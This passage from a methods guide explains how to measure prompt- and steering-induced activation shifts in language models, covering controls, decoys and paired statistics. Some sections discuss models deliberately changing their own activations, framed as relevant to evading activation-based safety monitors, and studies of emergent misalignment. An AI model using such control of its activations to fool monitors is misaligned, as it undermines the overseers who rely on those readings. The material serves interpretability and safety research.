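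Even when the text is identical, the difference in activations may reflect more than the intended trait. Nadaf repeated the procedure with prompts that asked for different writing styles and compared the main directions of the two sets of differences. About 18% of the shared reckless-versus-cautious subspace lay inside the style subspace, compared with 0.16% for random subspaces of the same size. So the reckless-versus-cautious contrast had a stylistic component.

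An activation carries information about both the words so far and the model's prediction of the next one. Under the cautious prompt, the model may give a high probability to "However" at a point where the supplied answer continues with "Then". The difference in activations between conditions therefore includes predictions of words that never appear in the text.

### Compare written and supplied sentences

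Nadaf's design doesn't show how much larger the shift would have been if the model had chosen its own words. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues compared fixed text with text the model chose in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025). They adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to raise or lower it.

Their sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. They used 600 sentences to fit directions in the model's activations, including one that separated moral from immoral sentences, and kept another 600 for the experiment. They then showed the model up to 256 sentences, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label showed whether the model's average activation over that sentence fell above or below the median along the chosen direction. The prompt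 did not describe the direction, and it ended with an instruction to imitate one of the two labels.

In the "explicit" version, the model wrote a new sentence. In the "implicit" version, Ji-An and colleagues supplied a sentence drawn at random from the dataset, so the instruction could change how the model processed the words but not the words themselves. They measured the effect size as Cohen's d between the projections when the instruction asked for label 1 and when it asked for label 0. They also swapped the labels in half of the design, which ruled out a simple reaction to the digits.

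The researchers tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and three Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion. They used five layers in each model and ran every combination of layer, direction and number of examples 100 times. The instruction had an effect in both versions, and the effect generally grew with depth and model size. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller, and it was close to zero in the early layers. It was also less specific, with more of the change falling on directions that the labels did not target than in the explicit version.

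When a model writes a sentence about returning a lost wallet, its activations are probably the ones that sentence would produce anyway. Ji-An and colleagues reach the same conclusion about freely generated tokens.

Dividing the implicit d by the explicit d would not give the direct share, though, because each d is a difference divided by a spread, and sentences written by the model may vary more or less than sentences drawn from a dataset. The implicit version also assigns sentences to the two instructions at random and treats the results as independent groups when computing d. Random assignment keeps the text from favouring either instruction on average, but variation between sentences still adds to the spread and can hide a small shift. Having the model read every sentence under both instructions and taking the difference for each sentence would remove that variation.

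*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) raises a different objection. The prompt tells the model to produce a sentence like those with a given label, so the activations may shift because the model is preparing such a sentence, even when the researchers then replace it with another. If so, the implicit effect is real but reflects planned text more than separate control over activations.

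### Give the model a sentence to copy

Lindsey's own experiment is designed to reduce this problem by separating the concept from the text. One prompt instructs a Claude model to write a given sentence while it "thinks about" an unrelated word, such as aquariums. A second version tells it not to think about that word. The model writes the sentence itself, so nobody has to prefill its response, and both versions should yield the same tokens because the wording is set in advance.

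Lindsey measured the cosine between the activation at each token of the sentence and a vector for the word. This vector came from activations recorded when the model was about to talk about the word. Cosines with vectors for unrelated words served as a baseline.

The main example used Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and 16 randomly chosen pairs of sentence and word. On average, the word's vector was more strongly present under "think" than under "don't think". The cosine often rose sharply at a few tokens, with no obvious pattern, so an average over the sentence would understate the peaks. The cosine was also often above the baseline under "don't think", so simply mentioning a word such as "aquariums" seems to leave some trace.

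Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models. All nine showed a stronger representation under "think" than under "don't think", and the gap was typically larger in the older, less capable models. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. By the final layer, the cosine had returned to the baseline in Opus 4.1 but was still above it in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey suggests that in the older models the shift is closer to an impulse to say the word.

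Since both instructions contain the word, the gap might only reflect the difference between a positive phrase and a negative one. Lindsey tested this on Opus 4.1 with pairs such as "There is such a thing as aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums", followed by the same writing task. The gap was much weaker or absent. Promising a reward if the model thought about the word, however, worked about as well as the plain instruction. The shift therefore seems to depend on what the model is asked to do, not just on whether the prompt mentions the concept favourably.

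This is fairly good evidence that an instruction can shift activations even without related words in the answer. It is weaker evidence about what the shift is, because the vectors come from moments when the model was about to discuss the concept. A high cosine could therefore still reflect a suppressed tendency to mention it. Lindsey concedes that the experiment shares this limitation with Ji-An and colleagues' work, and tries to mitigate it by stating in the prompt that the model need not write about the word. A replication should also compare token identifiers and discard sentences that the model copied incorrectly.

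### Split the shift into two parts

In the running example, the researcher can measure both effects with the same 100 questions. The model first answers every question under both prompts, which gives 200 answers. The researcher then runs each answer through the model under both prompts by teacher forcing, which takes 400 forward passes, and averages the layer-16 projections over the answer tokens in each pass. The table gives the mean over questions, relative to the neutral prompt with the neutral text.

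| | Neutral text | Cautious text |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral prompt** | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Cautious prompt** | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are what the researcher would see by just letting the model answer. The difference between them, 1.0, is the total shift. The researcher produces the other two cells, which never occur in ordinary use, by putting one prompt in front of the answer written under the other.

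Let $m(p, t)$ be the mean projection with prompt $p$ and text $t$, where $n$ stands for neutral and $c$ for cautious. Adding and subtracting $m(c, n)$ splits the total in two:

$$m(c,c) - m(n,n) = \underbrace{[m(c,n) - m(n,n)]}_{\text{direct: } 0.2} + \underbrace{[m(c,c) - m(c,n)]}_{\text{text-mediated: } 0.8}.$$

The direct shift changes the prompt and holds the neutral text fixed. The text-mediated shift changes the text and holds the cautious prompt fixed. But the researcher could equally well have added and subtracted $m(n, c)$:

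$$m(c,c) - m(n,n) = \underbrace{[m(c,c) - m(n,c)]}_{\text{direct: } 0.3} + \underbrace{[m(n,c) - m(n,n)]}_{\text{text-mediated: } 0.7}.$$

Both calculations are correct. The direct shift is 0.2 over the neutral text and 0.3 over the cautious text, possibly because attention can connect the word "fumes" with an instruction about risks but has no such connection to make with the name of a capital city. The difference of 0.1 is an interaction between prompt and text. Adding the 0.2 from the first equation to the 0.7 from the second leaves out this interaction and accounts for only 0.9 of the total.

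Averaging the two versions gives 0.25 for the direct shift and 0.75 for the text-mediated one. This is a reasonable convention when a single pair of numbers is needed, but it is no more correct than the other splits and it hides the interaction, so it is better to report all four cells. In this example, most of the shift comes through the text whichever split is used, and presenting the full 1.0 as the prompt's direct effect would overstate that effect by a factor of between three and five.

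A published direct shift is hard to interpret or compare with others unless the report says which text the researcher held fixed. Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations over responses that the model had written under the instruction, which corresponds to the 0.3 in the running example. Nadaf used answers written under a third prompt that belonged to neither side of the contrast. This would add another column to the example's table, and its direct shift could differ from both 0.2 and 0.3.

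The same table works for steering, with "vector off" and "vector on" in place of the two prompts. If the vector is active while the model reads the answer, the direct part includes the amount the residual stream carries forward automatically, which the researcher should subtract as before.

One useful check is to read the same answer twice under the same prompt. The two readings should differ only by rounding, and a larger difference points to a fault in the code. Another is to compare answer lengths. Cautious answers are often longer, and if projections drift as an answer goes on, part of the text-mediated shift will be an effect of length. The direct shift avoids this problem because both of its readings contain the same tokens.

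### Allow for what fixed text changes

A model might hardly ever have written the answer it is supplied with, and the model's activations may partly reflect that mismatch. In another experiment, Lindsey replaced a model's reply with a random word and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically replied that it was an accident. A neutral answer to the same question is much more plausible than a random word, but a model with a reckless persona would still be unlikely to write a careful answer.

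The researcher can measure how plausible a text is under each prompt. Mráz and Shenk use the average log-probability per token to compare answers of different lengths, and it suits this purpose as well:

$$\frac{\log P(a_1 \mid q) + \log P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) + \dots + \log P(a_T \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1})}{T},$$

where $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the answer's $T$ tokens and $q$ is everything before them, meaning the system prompt and the question. If the neutral answers average −0.5 under the neutral prompt and −0.9 under the cautious one, their tokens are typically about two-thirds as likely under the cautious prompt, since $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$. There is no natural cut-off, and some gap is unavoidable if the prompt does anything at all. But when the gap is large, the direct shift may be partly a response to unexpected text. A text that is about equally likely under both prompts would be a better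 choice.

The more basic limitation is that a prompt affects a model partly through the text the model writes. Suppose the cautious prompt makes the model warn about fumes in its first sentence, and this warning leads it to recommend opening a window in its third. The warning can't have this effect when the answer is fixed, so a small direct shift in activations doesn't mean that the prompt has little influence on behaviour.

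Showing that the instruction changes how the model processes the same words requires measuring the direct shift. The total shift is more relevant for predicting what a safety monitor would read from the activations during normal use, because the model will be choosing its own words. Ji-An and colleagues similarly expect real cases of models evading such monitors to fall between their two versions, probably closer to the one in which the model writes the sentence itself.

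## Build control prompts and control vectors

Teacher forcing removes differences in the answer, but the two system prompts in the running example still differ in wording. The cautious prompt may be more formal than the neutral one, or it may mention accidents. Either difference could move the activations along the caution direction without making the model more careful. To test for this, the researcher needs control prompts that share these features with the cautious prompt but don't ask for caution. Steering experiments need control vectors for the same reason.

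### Match the prompts on everything except the instruction

Length is the easiest difference to remove. A longer system prompt moves the question to a later position and gives the model more tokens to attend to, so it can change activations regardless of its content. Prompts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, so the researcher should count tokens in the complete input.

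Scrambling a prompt's words gives a control with the same vocabulary and about the same length. Nadaf used a scrambled placebo of matched length to test a prompt that makes bad behaviour in the training data seem unsurprising. The intact prompt weakened the first training step's push towards broad misalignment, and the placebo had about a tenth of that effect. The experiment measured training updates instead of activations, but the same control works for both. Scrambling can change how words split into tokens, so the tokens need to be counted again.

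The chat template, meaning the markers that separate system, user and assistant text, also has to match. Some templates insert a default system prompt if the researcher supplies none, so leaving the system prompt out is not the same as sending an empty one. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and passed the preference on through number sequences, as Morgulis and Hewitt did, but over ten generations, each a fresh copy of the original model. They trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt. When they sent an empty one instead, the tenth generation's shift along an owl-related direction fell to about 30% of its size, and the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 21% to zero.

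Topic and style are harder to match, because any instruction to be careful has a topic and a tone. It is usually easier to write extra prompts that each share one feature with the instruction. The table gives invented results for the running example at the last prompt token. All the prompts have the same length and template.

| System prompt | What it shares with the cautious prompt | Mean shift from neutral |
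|---|---|---|
| Cautious | | 1.0 |
| Cautious, reworded | The instruction | 0.9 |
| A second unrelated instruction | Only length and template | 0.1 |
| Cautious, words scrambled | Vocabulary | 0.3 |
| "Write formally" | Style | 0.2 |
| "The user works in accident prevention" | Topic | 0.4 |
| "Leave out warnings about risks" | Topic, with the opposite instruction | −0.6 |

The reworded prompt shows that the shift does not depend on one choice of words. The accident-prevention prompt produces a shift of 0.4, so topic might account for up to two-fifths of the original shift of 1.0. But the last prompt also mentions risks and moves the activations the other way, so vocabulary alone can't explain the result. Subtracting the sum of the control shifts from the original would be a mistake because the controls overlap. The scrambled prompt, for example, also contains topic words. It is safer to say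 that the cautious prompt's shift is 0.6 larger than that of its strongest control.

### Subtract the shift that a control produces

Difference-in-differences makes this kind of subtraction explicit. The researcher measures a change where the effect of interest should appear and again where it should not, then subtracts the second measurement from the first.

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, applies it to pairs of models, each made up of a base model trained only to continue text and an aligned model trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In the obvious comparison, the aligned model receives its chat template and the base model receives raw text, so the activation shift includes the effect of the template.

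To measure the effect of formatting, Nakamura recorded activations at the last prompt token for 200 harmful requests and counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to account for 95% of the total squared shift between the two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the count was about 46 when their formatting differed and 12 when both received the same template. It fell from about 34 to 17 in Gemma-2-9B and from about 34 to 16 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Formatting therefore accounted for most of the directions in Llama and about half in the others. These counts don't measure what share of the shift's length came from formatting.

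Matching the template did not isolate the effect of safety training, however. Nakamura compared the main direction of the shift with the "refusal direction", the aligned model's difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. With matched templates, the cosine was still only 0.18 to 0.39, because alignment training had also moved the activations on harmless questions and this common movement dominated. The remedy was to subtract the average shift on a control set $C$ of 200 harmless questions:

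$$\delta_i^{\mathrm{DiD}} = \big[h^{\mathrm{aligned}}(x_i) - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i)\big] - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\big[h^{\mathrm{aligned}}(c) - h^{\mathrm{base}}(c)\big].$$

After this subtraction, the cosine with the refusal direction rose to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen.

Part of this rise follows from the algebra. If $S$ is the set of harmful requests and bars denote means, the average of $\delta_i^{\mathrm{DiD}}$ is

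$$\big[\bar h^{\mathrm{aligned}}_S - \bar h^{\mathrm{aligned}}_C\big] - \big[\bar h^{\mathrm{base}}_S - \bar h^{\mathrm{base}}_C\big],$$

and the first bracket is the refusal direction itself. Nakamura's result shows that the subtraction removes the common movement. It is weaker evidence that two independent methods found the same thing.

A researcher comparing two prompts in one model can use the same logic. Suppose half of the 100 questions involve a hazard, and the cautious prompt shifts those by 1.4 units and the harmless ones by 0.6. The difference-in-differences, 0.8, is the extra shift on hazardous questions, excluding any effect that the prompt's length or tone has on all questions equally. But if the prompt also makes the model more cautious about harmless questions, the subtraction removes that effect too, so harmless questions are a poor control for a shift that is supposed to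 appear on every input.

A second pair of prompts avoids this problem. If the cautious prompt is formal and the neutral one casual, the researcher can write a formal and a casual version of an instruction about page layout. With $p_i(P)$ as the projection for question $i$ under prompt $P$,

$$D_i = \big[p_i(\text{cautious}) - p_i(\text{neutral})\big] - \big[p_i(\text{formal layout}) - p_i(\text{casual layout})\big].$$

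This removes the effect of formality if formality shifts the projection by the same amount in both pairs. The two shifts may differ in a transformer, so the calculation is worth repeating with another control pair. If both pairs use the same baseline prompt, its projection cancels, and $D_i$ is the cautious prompt's projection minus the control prompt's.

### Compare the direction with style and topic

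Control prompts test the shift, but the direction used to measure it may also contain style or topic. Nadaf used 12 pairs of descriptions to build each of three contrasts: reckless versus cautious, the style contrast mentioned earlier, and one for topic. Equal numbers matter because a contrast built from more varied prompts could cover more directions and overlap with others for that reason alone.

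Each contrast gave a subspace (a small set of perpendicular directions) in each of four domains, and a shared core across them. For two subspaces with $k$ directions each, the usual measure of overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{a=1}^{k}\sum_{b=1}^{k}(u_a \cdot w_b)^2,$$

where $u_a$ and $w_b$ are unit vectors along the directions. It is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/n$ for random ones in $n$ dimensions. With the 8 directions of Nadaf's cores in 5,120 dimensions, this gives the random level of 0.16% mentioned earlier.

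The reckless-versus-cautious subspaces from different domains overlapped at 0.513 on average. The style subspaces overlapped more, at 0.801, but this doesn't make style a better explanation. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, so any style contrast would score highly. A better test is how much of the reckless-versus-cautious core lies inside the other cores. This overlap was 0.182 for style and 0.097 for topic, both below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf fixed in advance.

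The core is clearly more than style, but the measure averages squared cosines, so 0.182 corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.43. A purely stylistic change could therefore produce a noticeable shift along some of the core's directions. The comparison with 0.513 is also imperfect, because that figure comes from single-domain subspaces and the other two come from cores pooled across domains.

When the overlap is substantial, the researcher can remove it from the direction before measuring. If $s$ is a unit vector for formality, the cleaned direction is

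$$v' = v - (v \cdot s)\,s.$$

Nadaf did this for a different overlap, between the reckless-versus-cautious directions and a direction for the model's usual assistant character, which had an average cosine of 0.565. Removing the original subspace from the activations during fine-tuning on bad advice had prevented broad misalignment, possibly by disturbing that character. Removing the subspace with the assistant direction taken out prevented misalignment just as completely, so damage to the assistant direction did not explain the effect.

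### Compare the steering vector with other vectors

Steering needs a separate set of controls, because adding any vector to a model's activations may change its output. The following four conditions rule out progressively more:

1. With no steering, the researcher sees the model's ordinary behaviour, and the difference from it is the intervention's total effect.
2. A random vector of equal length shows what a disturbance of that size does.
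3. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as French versus English, shows what a meaningful direction does even when its meaning is irrelevant.
4. A decoy, built by the same recipe from two sets of prompts about one concept, shows what the recipe produces when there is no difference in concept to find.

A random vector can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct while it wrote stories. They used a direction that predicted "social" events, which change relationships between characters, and measured the share of such events in each story. Every condition had 100 stories with matching random seeds. At strengths of 16 and 32 times the projection's standard deviation, a random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 11.2) and 7.8 points (2.7 to 12.9). This vector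 was perpendicular to the steering direction, so it had not simply pushed the model backwards along that direction.

The choice of baseline therefore changed the results. At strength 16, steering towards social events raised their share by 17.1 points compared with no steering and by 23.7 points compared with the random vector. Steering away from them lowered the share by 24.4 points compared with no steering and by 17.8 points compared with the random vector. At strength 8, whether steering towards social events seemed to work depended on the baseline. The increase was 3.6 points compared with no steering, with an interval that included zero, and 6.7 points compared with the random vector, with an interval from 1.9 to 11.1.

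But one random vector is too few to answer that question. The intervals measure how much the result would vary with other stories, not with other random vectors. A different random vector might have raised the share of social events. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Nadaf's random controls for steering and for removing the subspace also come from a single draw.

The number of vectors needed depends on the claim. If a steering vector were no more special than $K$ random ones, it would still have the largest effect of the whole group with probability

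$$\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

A steering vector that is no different from a random vector still has a 50% chance of producing the larger shift when compared with one random vector. It takes 19 random vectors to bring its chance of producing the largest shift down to 5%. A handful is enough to roughly estimate the average disturbance, but not to show that the steering vector is unusual.

Equal length doesn't make a random vector an equally strong disturbance either, because most of it lies outside the few dominant directions of real activations. A stricter control draws a random weight $w_i$ from a normal distribution for each of many recorded activations and computes

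$$r = \sum_i w_i\,(h_i - \bar h),$$

then rescales $r$ to the length of the steering vector. Random vectors made this way follow the same pattern of variation as real activations.

Removing random directions raises a similar problem. When Nadaf removed a random subspace during fine-tuning, the share of judged answers that were broadly misaligned hardly changed (27.5%, compared with 27.7%). But a few random dimensions out of 5,120 probably carry very little of the activation, so removing them barely changes it. Nadaf notes that the study had no control matched for how much of the activation the subspace carries.

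Vectors for unrelated concepts are a stronger control because they lie along directions that the model uses. They can also show whether a property is specific to the concept under study. Nakamura found that safety training produced a shift with few dimensions. Contrasts between English and French, or between questions and statements, also needed few dimensions, only about two to three times as many, so the low number does not by itself suggest that safety has an unusually simple representation.

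For steering, an unrelated control vector should come from the same method, layer and token as the target vector, and have the same length. The researcher should also check its cosine similarity with the target. Luo and colleagues found that a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to the original can have most of the original's effect, so a formality vector might be a poor "unrelated" control for a caution vector.

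### Build a decoy with the same recipe

Vo and colleagues built a decoy vector to test whether they were really detecting owls. They first computed an owl direction in the original model by subtracting the mean activation on ten neutral prompts from the mean on ten owl prompts, then rescaling the result to length 1. They computed a dolphin direction the same way. Their owl–dolphin contrast was the difference between these two directions, also rescaled to length 1. For the decoy, they subtracted one dolphin direction from another, using a different set of dolphin prompts for each.

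The last rescaling step makes this a demanding control. Two estimates of the dolphin direction should be similar, so their difference is a short vector that mostly reflects incidental differences in wording. Rescaling makes this vector as long as one from a real contrast.

In the tenth generation of owl-trained models, the size of the activation shift gave almost no information about its content. Activations had shifted from the original model by 11.8 to 14.3 units along the owl–dolphin contrast, but the decoy gave a similar 11.7 to 12.2. Directions made by splitting activations on neutral prompts into halves also reached 9.1 to 13.0 units at their 95th percentile.

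At the best layer, adding the owl–dolphin contrast to the original model made every completion mention an owl. With the decoy, at most 1.3% of completions mentioned an owl at any layer, and with a random vector, at most 3.7% did. In one comparison at equal strength, the decoy broke 16.2% of completions and the real contrast broke 17.0%, so the owl mentions were not a by-product of damage to the text.

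In the running example, the researcher can build a decoy from the cautious texts alone. They split the texts in half, subtract one half's mean activation from the other's, and rescale the result to the length of the caution vector. Swapping the halves reverses the decoy's sign, so only the absolute size of a shift along it is meaningful. Repeating the split many times gives a range of sizes for the cautious prompt's shift along the decoys. If the prompt's shift along the caution direction falls inside that range, the researcher has no evidence that the shift concerns caution.

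### Reassign the answer labels

A vector built from multiple-choice questions can encode the answer's letter as well as its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with NormBank, a dataset that classes behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They built their vectors from activations just before the answer, using prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters meant, which they call cross-encoding evaluation.

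A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" might be built with prompts in which A means taboo and C means expected. If the labels are then swapped so that A means expected and C means taboo, a vector that controls the judgement should push the model towards A, while one that controls the letter should still push it towards C.

The table shows results for four of the six possible assignments, averaged over four models and three pairs of judgements. Each number is the change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the answer being steered away from, minus the average effect of five random vectors.

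| Meaning of A, B, C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under the original assignment, the two explanations make the same prediction, so a test with those labels could not distinguish them. Under all five alternative assignments, the vectors' effects matched the letter more than the judgement. Under two of the five, the vectors moved the model away from the judgement they were meant to promote.

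Without steering, the models' accuracy with the new labels was only about 47% to 51%, where guessing would give 33%. The pattern might therefore have arisen because the models didn't understand the labels. But the pattern held when Gao and colleagues kept only the 309 pairs of situations that a model classified correctly under all six assignments.

They also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y, Z or 1, 2, 3. In all four models, the vector followed the label's place in its sequence (third for C, Z or 3) more than the row the option appeared in. But changing the symbols weakened the effect considerably. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.7 with the original letters to 1.0 with X, Y, Z and 0.3 with numbers, so much of the effect seems to depend on the letters themselves.

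The confound does not appear in every model or task. In this more detailed test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the judgement more than the label. On another dataset, which classes everyday actions as bad, ok or good, the averages over models also followed the judgement more than the label under all five new assignments. A researcher therefore has to run the test for each vector, because the result from another model or task may not apply.

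The same problem affects the measurement of prompts. If the caution direction came from questions in which A was always the careful answer, a shift along it could mean that the prompt made the model more likely to write "A". Building the direction under every assignment of letters to answers and averaging the results, as Gao and colleagues did for one of their controls, pairs each judgement with each letter equally often. This should cancel most of the letter's contribution. Another way to avoid the problem is to build the direction from texts without answer letters.

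### Match each explanation to a control

The table lists the alternative explanations that remain once the text is fixed, with the control that tests each of them.

| Alternative explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Prompt length or the question's position | Equal token counts |
| Chat template or default system prompt | The same template, checked in the full list of tokens |
| Vocabulary | The same prompt with its words scrambled |
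| Topic | A prompt on the same topic without the instruction, and one with the opposite instruction |
| Writing style | A prompt that changes only style, and a direction with the style component removed |
| One particular wording | Several rewordings of both prompts |
| A formatting or style effect common to two prompt pairs | Difference-in-differences with a control pair |
| Any disturbance of that size | At least 19 random vectors of equal length, drawn to match the variation of real activations |
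| Any meaningful direction | Vectors for unrelated concepts, with a low cosine to the target |
| Accidents of the recipe or its texts | Decoys built from two sets of texts about the same concept |
| The answer's letter or number | New meanings for the labels, and new symbols, with the vector fixed |
| The answer's place in the list | Shuffled options |

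## Test whether the shift is consistent

Control prompts and control vectors show what a shift depends on, but an average doesn't show how many inputs contributed to the shift. In the running example, the average direct shift over the neutral text was 0.2 units. The activations might have shifted by about that much on all 100 questions, or by a lot on a few and not at all on the rest. To find out, the researcher has to look at the 100 individual differences $\Delta_i$.

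### Measure size and consistency separately

Cohen's d divides the mean shift by the spread of the projections across inputs. The paired effect size, $d_z$, divides the same mean by the spread of the differences:

$$d = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s}, \qquad d_z = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta}.$$

When both conditions have the same spread, the earlier formula for paired differences, $s_\Delta = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ with $r$ as the correlation between conditions, links the two:

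$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}.$$

$d_z$ equals $d$ when $r = 0.5$ and is larger when the correlation is higher. Suppose the answer-token averages in the running example have a spread of 4.0 units under each prompt, and their differences have a spread of 0.5. Then $d = 0.2/4.0 = 0.05$ and $d_z = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, which implies a correlation of 0.992.

Two other measures use only the order of the values. Sign consistency is the share of inputs whose shift has the same sign as the average. For normally distributed differences it equals $\Phi(|d_z|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a $d_z$ of 0.4 gives about 66%. Cliff's delta compares every value $X$ from one condition with every value $Y$ from the other:

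$$\delta_{\text{Cliff}} = P(X > Y) - P(Y > X).$$

| Measure | What it compares | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Mean shift with the spread across questions | 0.05 |
| Cliff's delta | All cautious readings with all neutral readings | 0.03 |
| $d_z$ | Mean shift with the spread of the differences | 0.4 |
| Sign consistency | Each question with itself | 66% |

Cohen's d and Cliff's delta are the right measures for a monitor that must identify the preceding prompt from a single activation. With $d = 0.05$, the best possible threshold would be correct about 51% of the time. $d_z$ and sign consistency are the relevant measures for the claim that the prompt shifts activations in the same direction on most questions.

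$d_z$ can be large even when the shift is small. If projections shifted by 0.002 units on average, and the shifts had a spread of 0.001, $d_z$ would be 2, although the average shift would be only a two-thousandth of the spread in projections between questions. At the layer where a researcher adds a steering vector, every projection rises by the same amount, so the shifts have zero spread and $d_z$ is infinite. Nadaf points out more generally that as the spread shrinks towards zero, any difference gives a huge standardised effect size.

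Also, $d_z$ doesn't prove that a shift is widespread. If 14 of the 100 questions moved by 1.45 units and the other 86 didn't move, the mean would still be 0.2, the spread 0.5 and $d_z$ 0.4. A report should include a plot of the 100 differences sorted by size, which would show this pattern.

Keeping the signs also matters, because absolute values don't average to zero when there is no effect. With 100 values in each of two groups drawn from the same distribution, the average absolute Cohen's d is about 0.11. Ji-An and colleagues report signed d for the direction an instruction targeted, but only absolute d for other directions, where they had no expected sign.

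### Calculate how many inputs the test needs

The test statistic for a paired comparison is the mean difference divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}} = d_z\sqrt{N}.$$

With 100 questions, the running example gives $t = 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, and a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.30 units.

To plan an experiment, one works backwards from the power, which is the chance of detecting a shift of a given size. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates fall within 0.84 standard errors below the true value, or above it, 80% of the time. For 80% power, the true shift therefore needs to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors from zero. Solving for the number of inputs gives

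$$N_{\text{paired}} = \left(\frac{2.80}{d_z}\right)^2 = 49, \qquad N_{\text{unpaired}} = 2\left(\frac{2.80}{d}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}300 \text{ per group}.$$

The ratio between the two is $1 - r$, so pairing helps more as the correlation between the conditions increases. An unpaired test with 100 questions per prompt would almost certainly miss this shift.

The 49 questions are enough to detect an average shift, but showing directly that most questions move upwards takes a larger sample. If 66% of questions move upwards, a test that only counts signs would need nearly 80 questions to have the same power. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval around that 66% runs from about 56% to 75%.

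### Check the formulas on a published contrast

Nadaf reports all of these statistics for a single comparison, which concerns training gradients instead of activations but uses the same calculations. Nadaf had a misaligned and an aligned answer to each of 75 prompts, and took the difference between their log-probabilities. For each prompt, Nadaf then computed how fast this difference would rise under the first weight update from fine-tuning on insecure code, and under the slightly different first update from fine-tuning on the same code presented as educational material.

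The insecure update raised it faster by an average of 1.297 million nats per unit step (95% interval 0.710 to 1.877 million). A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. The number is large because a unit step changes every trained parameter by 1.

A reader can recover $d_z$ from the interval alone. Half its width is about 0.58 million, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.30 million. Multiplying by $\sqrt{75}$ gives a spread of 2.58 million between the paired differences, so $d_z$ is about 0.50. Nadaf's own figure is 0.502. The unpaired d was only 0.080, and the two conditions correlated at 0.988 across prompts. Putting those into the formula gives

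$$\frac{0.080}{\sqrt{2(1-0.988)}} \approx 0.52,$$

or 0.51 with less rounding. The small remaining gap is what one would expect if the two spreads aren't quite equal. Under normality, a $d_z$ of 0.502 predicts a positive difference for 69% of prompts, and Nadaf found one for 52 of 75, which is also 69%.

Nadaf's Cliff's delta was 0.075. The appendix describes a paired version of this statistic, but counting signs within pairs would give $0.69 - 0.31$, or about 0.39, so the published value almost certainly comes from comparing every prompt in one condition with every prompt in the other. Papers often don't make clear which comparison they used, and here the choice changes the result by a factor of five.

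Nadaf describes the effect as consistent but not large, and it did not appear in the trained models' freely written answers. The description seems fair for the average, though 69% means that nearly a third of the prompts went the other way. Those prompts weren't spread evenly over topics. Nadaf divides the prompts into 23 categories. In the six categories with five prompts each, which have names such as "quick buck" and "dinner party", 27 of 30 differences were positive. In the other 17, only 25 of 45 were positive, which is hard to distinguish from chance, including 5 of 13 in the category on vulnerable users.

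### Treat the prompt as the unit

Standard errors shrink as the number of independent observations grows, so counting the same observation many times makes a result look more certain than it is. In the running example, 100 answers of 200 tokens would give 20,000 token-level differences, but the differences within an answer tend to be correlated because its tokens share a question and a context. The researcher should first average the differences within each answer, then treat the 100 averages as the data.

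Repeated answers to the same question cause the same problem. One of Nadaf's evaluations had 5,200 answers to 8 questions. If answers to the same question were almost identical, treating all 5,200 as independent would make the standard error about 25 times too small, since $\sqrt{5{,}200/8} \approx 25$. More answers per question reduce the noise in each question's average, but they can't show how the effect varies between questions.

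Nadaf groups paraphrases and repeated answers into 75 prompt clusters. These clusters may not be fully independent, because the five prompts in a category such as "quick buck" look like variants of one question. A rough check is to average within each of the 23 categories. The mean of the category averages is 1.44 million, about 3.1 standard errors from zero, compared with 4.3 for the 75 clusters, so the average effect remains but the evidence for it is weaker.

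A sign-flip test gives a p-value for paired data without assuming a normal distribution. If the prompt had no effect, "cautious" and "neutral" would be interchangeable labels, and swapping them on any question would reverse the sign of its difference. The test therefore has four steps:

1. Compute the mean of the observed differences.
2. Multiply each difference by +1 or −1 at random and compute the mean again.
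3. Repeat this $B$ times, typically 10,000.
4. Count how many of the random means are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The two-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : |T_b| \ge |\bar\Delta|\}}{B + 1},$$

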